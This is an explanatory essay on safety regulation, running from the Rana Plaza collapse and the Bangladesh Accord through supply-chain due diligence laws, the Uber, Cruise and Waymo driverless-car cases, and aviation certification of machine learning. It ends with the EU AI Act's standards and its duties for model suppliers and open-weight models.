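The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers, and injuring about 2,500. The owner had permission for a commercial building but had illegally converted it to house factories. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse. A bank and shops on the lower floors stayed closed the next morning, but factory managers told their workers to come in.

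At least two of the factories had been through "social audits", the inspections that Western brands use to check suppliers against a code of conduct. The auditors checked working hours, child labour and fire precautions, among other things. Their job did not include checking whether the building was structurally sound, so a factory could pass without the buyer learning that its building might collapse.

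Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. It worked like this:

1. Each brand disclosed which factories it bought from.
2. Independent engineers inspected the structure, wiring and fire protection of each factory. The Accord published their reports and set deadlines for repairs.
3. The factory made the repairs, the engineers checked them, and the brands had to make sure that the factory could afford them.
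4. If a factory refused, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
5. If a brand broke its own promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration.

The fourth step gave the engineers' reports much of their force, because a factory that lost one customer could not simply replace it with another from the same group of more than 200. The unions used the fifth step to bring two arbitration cases in 2016, and one brand paid $2.3 million to settle.

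*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) reports that by March 2018 the engineers had found 131,953 hazards in 1,621 factories and confirmed repairs to 97,235 of them, or 74%. In 2013, 97% of factories had exit gates that could trap workers in a fire, and 96.5% of factories had since dealt with the problem. The engineers also found 50 buildings at such severe risk of collapse that workers had to leave them temporarily. The Accord excluded 96 factories. Its budget was $11 million a year, roughly $6,800 per factory or $4.40 per worker, excluding repairs.

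However, the Accord was slow. Near the end of its five years, 1,247 factories were behind schedule and 823 still lacked adequate fire alarms. The Accord also did not cover most of the small workshops that larger factories passed work on to. By one 2015 estimate, these unregistered subcontractors made up 54% of the country's garment factories.

### Effects on wages, jobs and prices

*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) uses six national labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries, chosen so that both groups had followed similar trends before the Rana Plaza collapse. Garment workers' conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. Women's wages first rose by about 20% relative to the comparison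 group, but by 2016 they were 20–25% below it.

The fall in wages is worrying because factories may have paid for safety partly by paying women less. But the study measured the combined effect of everything that changed for garment workers after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and brands' growing reluctance to use subcontractors, so it does not show how much of the fall the Accord caused.

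The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* uses a similar method and estimates that the reaction to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017. Bossavie and colleagues, however, found no noticeable fall in total garment employment. Both can be right, because the first estimate compares actual jobs with the number there might otherwise have been. The industry had grown by 15.5% a year since the early 1980s and could not have kept up that pace forever, so the estimate depends heavily on predicting when growth would have slowed anyway.

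Meeting safety requirements does not seem to have ruined factory owners financially. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) compared 179 firms in the Accord or the Alliance, a less binding programme set up by American brands, with 143 firms in neither. Output per worker rose at member firms, but their profits and access to markets did not change significantly. Factories that joined may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for.

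The most reliable study is *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024), published in a leading economics journal. It reports a randomised trial of one part of the Alliance's programme. The Alliance enforced a legal requirement for joint committees of workers and managers, similar to those at U.S. Steel a century earlier, in 41 factories chosen at random from 84. Enforcement improved legal compliance, physical safety and safety awareness, without a significant loss of efficiency. But badly managed factories did not become safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

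Meanwhile the brands were paying less. Anner found that the price of Bangladeshi trousers exported to the United States had fallen by 13% since the collapse. Cheaper cotton cannot explain all of the fall, because between 2015 and 2017 cotton prices rose by 22% while trouser prices fell by 11%. Anner compared prices over time without a control group, so the Accord may have had nothing to do with the fall. But the factories financed most of the repairs themselves, and lower prices made that harder.

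Building collapses are too rare for any of these studies to measure how many deaths the Accord prevented. The best reason to think it prevented some is that workers had to leave 50 buildings.

### Laws that bind the buyer

The Accord bound only the brands that signed it. Prentice and Wickramasingha (2025), in *Just transition in Bangladesh's readymade garment industry*, credit it with inspiring European laws that make large buyers answerable for their suppliers whether they volunteer or not. These laws protect workers, local people and the environment. They would not have caught Takata's defect, which falls under the ordinary rules on vehicle recalls. (The EU AI Act has separate duties for companies that supply parts of AI systems.)

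Germany's supply chain act took effect in 2023 and since 2024 has applied to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. The risks it lists include obviously inadequate safety at work. A company has four main duties:

- Analyse the risks in its own business and at its direct suppliers at least once a year, and act on what it finds.
- Name somebody, such as a human rights officer, to monitor this work. Senior management must ask about it at least once a year.
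- Run a complaints procedure that suppliers' workers can also use.
- Keep records and publish an annual report.

Fines can reach €8 million, or 2% of worldwide turnover for companies that turn over more than €400 million. The government can also bar a company from public contracts for up to three years. But the act requires a company only to make an appropriate effort, and does not hold it liable merely because a supplier's building collapses. A company also has much lighter duties for indirect suppliers, which it has to investigate only when it has concrete signs of a problem. If a German retailer buys shirts through an importer, the factory that sews them is an indirect supplier.

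The EU's due diligence directive of 2024 was meant to cover more of the supply chain and apply to companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025 and cut it back in early 2026, before it applied to any company. It will start in July 2029 and cover EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. The revision also capped fines at 3% of turnover and dropped the EU-wide rule on when victims can sue for damages. In September 2025 the German government proposed to abolish the annual report required by Germany's own supply chain law and to keep fines only for serious violations.

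### Is it only paperwork?

Business groups pressed for these cuts, arguing that companies were filling in questionnaires that protected nobody. Rana Plaza partly supports that complaint, because the audited factories there had paperwork too. A large buyer can also meet its duties on paper by sending forms to hundreds of small suppliers, who have a strong incentive to give acceptable answers.

Worse, buyers may simply leave. Bossavie and colleagues cite research which found that an American law against "conflict minerals", which finance armed groups, harmed infant health in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Accord guarded against this by committing brands to keep buying from Bangladesh while the factories made repairs. The German act requires companies to try to fix a problem before they drop a supplier, but it does not require them to promise any orders.

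The German act has had at least some practical effect. In 2023 lorry drivers for a Polish haulier went on strike at a German motorway rest area over unpaid wages. The authority that enforces the act questioned German companies whose goods the drivers carried, and the drivers eventually got their money. The strike had attracted a lot of publicity, so the act may not have contributed much to that outcome, and one pay dispute is weak evidence that the act makes distant factories safer.

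The charge of useless paperwork is therefore plausible against a law that a company can satisfy with a risk analysis and a questionnaire, but not against the Accord. Its published reports mattered because engineers had visited the buildings, someone returned to check the repairs, and factories that refused to make them lost their customers. Companies could meet their legal duties in the same way, and some already have a way to do so. A local body took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in 2020, but the Accord's international successor now also runs a programme in Pakistan and still publishes lists of supplier factories, as the International Accord's *Factory Disclosure* page shows.

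## Learning software in cars and aircraft

On the night of 18 March 2018, a driverless test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Engineers write most vehicle software as explicit rules, but driverless cars recognise their surroundings largely through machine learning. A machine learning program adjusts many internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, so engineers don't write a description of what a pedestrian looks like.

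### What the Uber car detected

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed what the software made of Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
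| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her when the car was about 350 feet away. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber did train its human operators to expect such people, using motorised dummies on a test track, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

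At 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's software could no longer avoid the crash without exceeding its braking limit of 0.71 g. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and never to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. Braking at the limit immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies feared that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

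### The missing safety manager

Uber was relying on the operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but it also considered her inattention a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had made such inattention more likely in late 2017, when it cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. A camera filmed her, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers.

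Uber's driverless car division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations was also responsible for safety. The NTSB called the division's safety culture inadequate and tied this to specific things Uber had failed to do, which kept the finding from being circular. Uber afterwards restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

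### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The taxi hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the software then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, and the car followed its instructions correctly, but it had misclassified this collision.

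Cruise employees met regulators the next day. Many people in the company already knew about the dragging, but the employees at the meetings didn't mention it. They had planned to let a video show it, but poor internet connections disrupted the video. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, noted that the firm's clients included GM, Cruise's parent, and that its report barely covered Cruise's dealings with GM. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's admission to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an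 investigation. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine, having already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. GM stopped funding the taxis that December.

### Harm without a broken part

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, but the car industry's main standard on electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. Engineers list what could go wrong if a component failed and rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The worst combinations require the strictest development and testing. The standard would apply to a broken laser scanner, but it does not cover a working scanner and a working program that together label a woman with a bicycle "unknown object".

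ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers this second kind of danger. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that a system cannot handle safely even when nothing in it has failed, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk. They can then retrain the software, add another sensor, or keep the car off such roads at night. They must also use varied simulations and road tests to search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, although they can never know how many remain. Herzberg's crossing was a known kind of situation, since Uber's own operators saw people cross like that all the time.

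UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For Uber's route, part of one might have looked like this:

- Claim: at up to 45 mph, the car will not hit people who cross away from a crosswalk.
- Argument: it detects them in time to stop, follows their movement even if it is unsure what they are, and has separate emergency brakes in case it misses them.
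- Evidence: night tests with dummies pushing bicycles, and records of missed pedestrians from road tests.
- Warning sign: a count of how often the classification of a nearby object changes, with a limit above which testing stops.

Uber could not honestly have written the second line. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark, so the quality of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

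American law does not require car makers to follow any of these three standards. EU rules adopted in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to have a safety management system, which authorities audit.

### The crash reporting order

NHTSA has relied on crash reports instead. Since June 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that occur while automation is driving the car or within 30 seconds after it stops. The requirement covers both driverless systems and driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but a human must keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or if an airbag inflates. Operators of driverless systems must also report within five days if a vehicle needs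 towing, and must report most lesser crashes monthly. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Companies no longer have to report driver-assistance crashes in which the only consequence was a tow, and they have more than one day to report the most serious crashes. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway and that companies usually called about notable crashes at once. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports objected to the lost data and complained that the agency had done little about underreporting. The order runs until April 2028, and in 2026 NHTSA applied to renew its clearance to collect the reports.

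The order covers only physical impacts, whereas aviation also collects reports of near misses. A company does not have to report a driverless car that speeds through a construction site without touching anyone. Companies also do not have to report how far their cars drove, so the order does not produce crash rates.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate a rate. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, and dividing one by the other gives approximate totals:

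| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections.

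The "expected" column is hard to estimate. Waymo's researchers start with police records of human crashes in the same areas and divide by the miles people drove there. They raise the count of minor injuries because people often don't report them to the police. They also adjust for where the taxis drive. Suppose humans have ten injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, for an average of 3.6. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair comparison is a human rate of 7.6. This adjustment makes Waymo look better, but it is reasonable if downtown streets are more dangerous for everyone.

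Critics object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026) and that Waymo analyses its own record. They also note that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so beating it does not mean beating a sober person in a new car. Severe crashes are also still so few that three more would lower the 95% to about 90%. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect only about three deaths over this distance.

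The objection about self-assessment does not apply to an independent study by the IIHS, the insurers' institute. In a comparison covering about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reported that Austin was an exception. The 68% reduction is smaller than the reductions Waymo itself reports, but still very large. Waymo's cars are very probably much safer than average human drivers on the streets where they operate.

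### The recalls of 2026

Self-driving cars can have a low crash rate and still make mistakes that few human drivers would make. On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. CBS News reported that an earlier recall followed incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Nobody was hurt in the eleven autumn incidents, but California banned the cars from its freeways because of the danger to construction workers. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a permanent fix.

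The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. Nobody had to find each car and replace a part, as was necessary with Takata's airbags.

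A software repair is harder to verify than a mechanical one. A mechanic can see that a new airbag inflator is in place, but an engineer who retrains a network has to test it on many buses, streets and weather conditions, and check that it has not become worse at something else. Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company installed a fix across its fleet by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

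NHTSA and the NTSB are examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla's Cybercab meets federal standards (Techdirt, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, 2026). American manufacturers certify their own cars, so questions about compliance can arise after a model is on the road.

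The US federal government is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). These could address the cars' behavior around school buses and in construction zones, which crash statistics largely miss.

### Why aircraft certification does not fit a trained network

Aviation regulators check software before an aircraft carries passengers. Under the main standard, DO-178C, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, write code for them, and keep records linking each requirement to its code and tests. On the repaired 737 MAX, for example, MCAS must not act if the two angle sensors disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. An inspector can find that comparison in the code and see tests on either side of the limit. For the most critical software, engineers must also show that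 their tests exercised every condition in the code.

Suppose a trained network finds the runway in a camera image. Its code consists mostly of repeated multiplication and addition, so processing a single photograph may run nearly every line. Tests could cover all the code without showing whether the network recognises a runway in the rain. That ability depends on millions of trained numbers, and no engineer can link any one of them to a requirement about rain.

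More testing cannot close the gap on its own. If a system passes n independent, realistic tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that:

failure rate < 3 ÷ n

A million hours of testing without a failure would show that the system fails less than three times per million hours. The limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion hours, so it would take three billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone that a system meets it.

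The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants developers to justify the data and the training as well as the code. It calls this "learning assurance". For the runway network, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the airports, weather, light and approach angles in which the network may operate.
2. Show that the training images cover those conditions and have correct labels.
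3. Train the network, then measure its errors on images that played no part in training, including slightly altered ones.
4. Freeze the network, so that it cannot go on learning in flight, and test it again on the aircraft's own computer.
5. Monitor it in service and alert the pilot when conditions fall outside the defined range.

A designer can also limit how much depends on the network. Conventional software could compare the network's runway position with satellite navigation and signal the pilot to abandon the landing if the two disagree. A higher failure rate would then be acceptable for the network, provided that the same fog or fault could not cause errors in both the network and satellite navigation.

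*A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) traces how EASA has extended its guidance in stages. The 2021 guidance covered software that assists a human, a 2023 draft added systems that share tasks with a human, and the agency planned to issue guidance on fully autonomous systems in 2028. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to bring aviation into line with the EU AI Act. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. The FAA published its own roadmap in 2024, which also starts with networks that stop learning before they enter service.

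Up to 2025, neither EASA nor the FAA had approved a trained network for a critical flight function on an airliner. Airlines use machine learning mostly on the ground, for example to predict when parts will need maintenance. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA approved in 2020, can land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses, but it uses conventional software. The main exception is small drones, some of which use trained networks to avoid obstacles. American rules let many small drones fly without design certification.

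## The EU AI Act: product standards and supply chain duties for AI

Aviation regulators can examine a trained neural network before it is used on an airliner. Most AI products face no such check, including software that decides which job applicants an employer sees. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the riskier ones much as European law already regulated machinery and lifts.

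Since 1985, European product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to private standards bodies. The law on lifts, for example, requires a device to stop a lift from falling freely, and a standard describes such devices and how to test them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, checks each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a manufacturer who follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers, which lawyers call a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer may choose another solution but must then show, without the presumption, that it meets the law. American states, by contrast, made the boiler code compulsory.

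Manufacturers of most machinery may check their own products, but lifts must be checked by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has found competent. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own claim that the product complies with EU law, and often nobody else has checked.

The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside check, such as lifts and medical devices. The others are used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets credit.

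### A hiring tool, step by step

Suppose a small company sells software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. It builds the software on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks, from a larger supplier. Once the high-risk rules apply, the small company has to do the following:

1. Decide whether the tool is high-risk. Hiring is on the list, but a tool that only converted CVs to a standard layout could be exempt, if the company documented its reasons and registered the tool. Software that ranks people cannot use this exemption.
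2. List the foreseeable harms, such as misreading foreign qualifications or rejecting too many women, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.
3. Check that the data are suitable and representative, and test the tool's accuracy.
4. Make the software keep logs, design it so that a person can overrule it, and state its accuracy in the instructions.
5. Run a quality management system, which is a documented routine for design, testing and corrections.
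6. Assess the tool against the requirements, sign the declaration, attach the CE mark and enter the tool in an EU database.
7. Monitor the tool after the sale, correct faults and report serious incidents.

No outsider has to examine the tool before the sixth step. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition can require assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

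This resembles the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own models. But the car regulator can buy a car and crash it, and defective cars leave wrecks that investigators can examine. An applicant whose CV the software misread usually gets only a rejection. To help expose such faults, the Act requires employers to tell applicants that they use the tool, and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. A single applicant still can't see a pattern across thousands of rejections, so finding one depends largely on whether authorities ask for the logs.

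### Why only one standard was ready

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had finished one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system in step 5, and the rest were still in development. The Commission gave EN 18286 legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

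A committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards by consensus, which is slow. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. The committee was also writing rules for a technology whose testing methods were still changing, whereas the boiler code could build on rules that Massachusetts had already tried.

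The delay helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the duties. Rules for listed uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment also moved machinery, one of the original examples of the method, out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by 2 August 2028.

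Products that reach the market before the deadline are also exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. If the company sells its first copy of the hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the requirements. Most software companies update their products often, so the exemption may not last long for them, but it also gives a company a reason to delay an update that would make its tool safer.

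In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. She considers the duties too demanding from the start. The postponement made sense for small companies, which would otherwise have had to interpret the law alone. But it will have achieved little if the standards are still missing in December 2027.

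### Who writes them

National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. An independent expert may also be a consultant, which could explain part of the difference. Outsiders can't easily check either figure, because the membership list omits employers and the committee's code of conduct discourages participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

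The Commission says it cannot see those affiliations either. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that makes AI systems and the committee needs their expertise. This is a reasonable objection to excluding the companies, but it doesn't justify leaving their participation undisclosed.

Smaller interests do have some influence. An association for small businesses chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness, and the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman still found important questions open. They matter because harmonised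 standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. That November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Can a standard say what is fair?

In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the standards bodies would end up making value judgements for which they had neither the expertise nor a democratic mandate. Opening the meetings to the public would not answer that objection.

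The hiring tool shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and half of the men but a quarter of the women have the required qualification. For both sexes, the tool puts forward 80% of the qualified applicants and, by mistake, 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants put forward | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 |
| Unqualified applicants put forward | 100 of 500 | 150 of 750 |
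| All applicants put forward | 500 (50%) | 350 (35%) |
| Share of those put forward who are qualified | 80% | 57% |

The tool makes mistakes at the same rate for both sexes, yet it recommends far more men. The company could adjust it to recommend equal numbers of men and women, but then the error rates would differ. With these applicants, the numbers and the error rates can both be equal only if the tool is no better than chance at recognising who is qualified.

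A technical committee can specify how to calculate each of these figures, but it has no technical way to decide which should be equal or how large a gap is tolerable. Public agencies have sometimes made that choice. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. This tool would fail this test, because 35% is only seven tenths of 50%.

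CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents EN 18286 as a way to turn legal requirements into practical processes that people can verify. The standards bodies also point out that anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. The Commission says that it checks every standard against the law and that the European Parliament or a member state can object to one. A company that follows a standard must still obey discrimination law.

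These safeguards make it harder for a bad standard to become law, but they do not set an acceptable error rate. The Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the standards require each company to choose a threshold and justify it, the company will in effect set its own limit. The boiler committee could agree on a safety factor because nobody wanted a boiler to burst, and a government agency chose the limit for head injuries in crash tests. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" for AI, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

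### What a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 shows

Companies can already have their management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, with internal audits and reviews by senior managers, much like an airline's safety management system. An outside auditor interviews staff and samples records, and usually returns every year.

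The certificate shows that the auditor found this system working in the part of the organisation the certificate covers. It does not show that any particular product is accurate or safe. The hiring company might satisfy the auditor by recording that its tool rejects too many qualified women, putting somebody in charge of the problem and setting a review date, even if it kept selling the tool. Boeing had likewise recorded the hazard of undocumented removals before the door plug blew out.

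The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the Act's quality management standard, partly because it uses a different concept of risk. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which are usually the organisation's own. The Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm, so losing a large customer would count as a risk only under the ISO definition. The difference is smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to consider the effects of their AI on individuals and society.

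A certified company doesn't have to start again. According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026*, the British edition of the new standard, it can use a table that maps the Act's obligations to its existing system. But EN 18286 is also a management standard, so a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act only on quality management. The company must still show that the tool itself meets the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

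### What a model supplier has to tell its customers

The hiring company cannot meet those requirements without knowing something about the model inside its tool. Since August 2025 the Act has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to give such customers documentation and keep it up to date. This covers the tasks the model is meant for, the uses the supplier forbids, how to build the model into other software, the size and format of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. It should be enough for the customer to understand what the model can and cannot do. (A separate EU code of practice covers how the companies with the most capable models manage risk.)

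The company that sells the hiring tool has to test the model on job applications, and the model's supplier does not, since the tool is the high-risk product. The company also needs to know when the supplier changes the model, because a new version may rank the same CVs differently. At GM, investigators lost years because an engineer had changed a switch without changing its part number.

A company that buys an AI system also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore take on these duties without writing any software.

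A different test applies to companies that modify a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. The computing needed to train a model of fixed size is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Suppose the supplier trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and the hiring company trains it further on a billion tokens from old CVs. The extra training would use about one 15,000th of the original computing. To reach the threshold, the company would need about five trillion tokens.

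The high threshold spares small companies from documenting a model they have barely altered. But computing is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a report on Chinese models that someone can remove the safeguards from a capable downloadable model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That would make the model far more dangerous while staying well below the one-third threshold.

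### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run and modify the model on their own computers. The Act exempts a developer from documenting a model for customers if the licence is free and open and the developer publishes the weights, a description of the model's structure and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

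The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under the Commission's guidelines, it also does not cover models whose licence makes large commercial users negotiate separate terms. The House report describes some new Chinese licences of this kind, so the developers of those models may have to give European customers the full documentation.

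Models with downloadable weights are much harder to trace than aircraft parts. People can copy the weights, alter them, rename them and build them into other products, and the developer has no list of the copies and no means of recalling them. An airline that had bought engine parts from AOG Technics could search its maintenance records for the supplier's name. Tracing is easier still for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer knows its customers. It can also change the model for all of them at once.

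Engineers can identify an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. But even slight extra training changes the hash, though the model may keep almost everything it learned, including any flaws. Tracing modified models therefore requires every company along the supply chain to keep honest records of what each model came from.

### Chinese models in American products

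The House report, published on 20 November 2026, treats this lack of traceability as a national security problem. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, investigated why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Companies chose them mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems.

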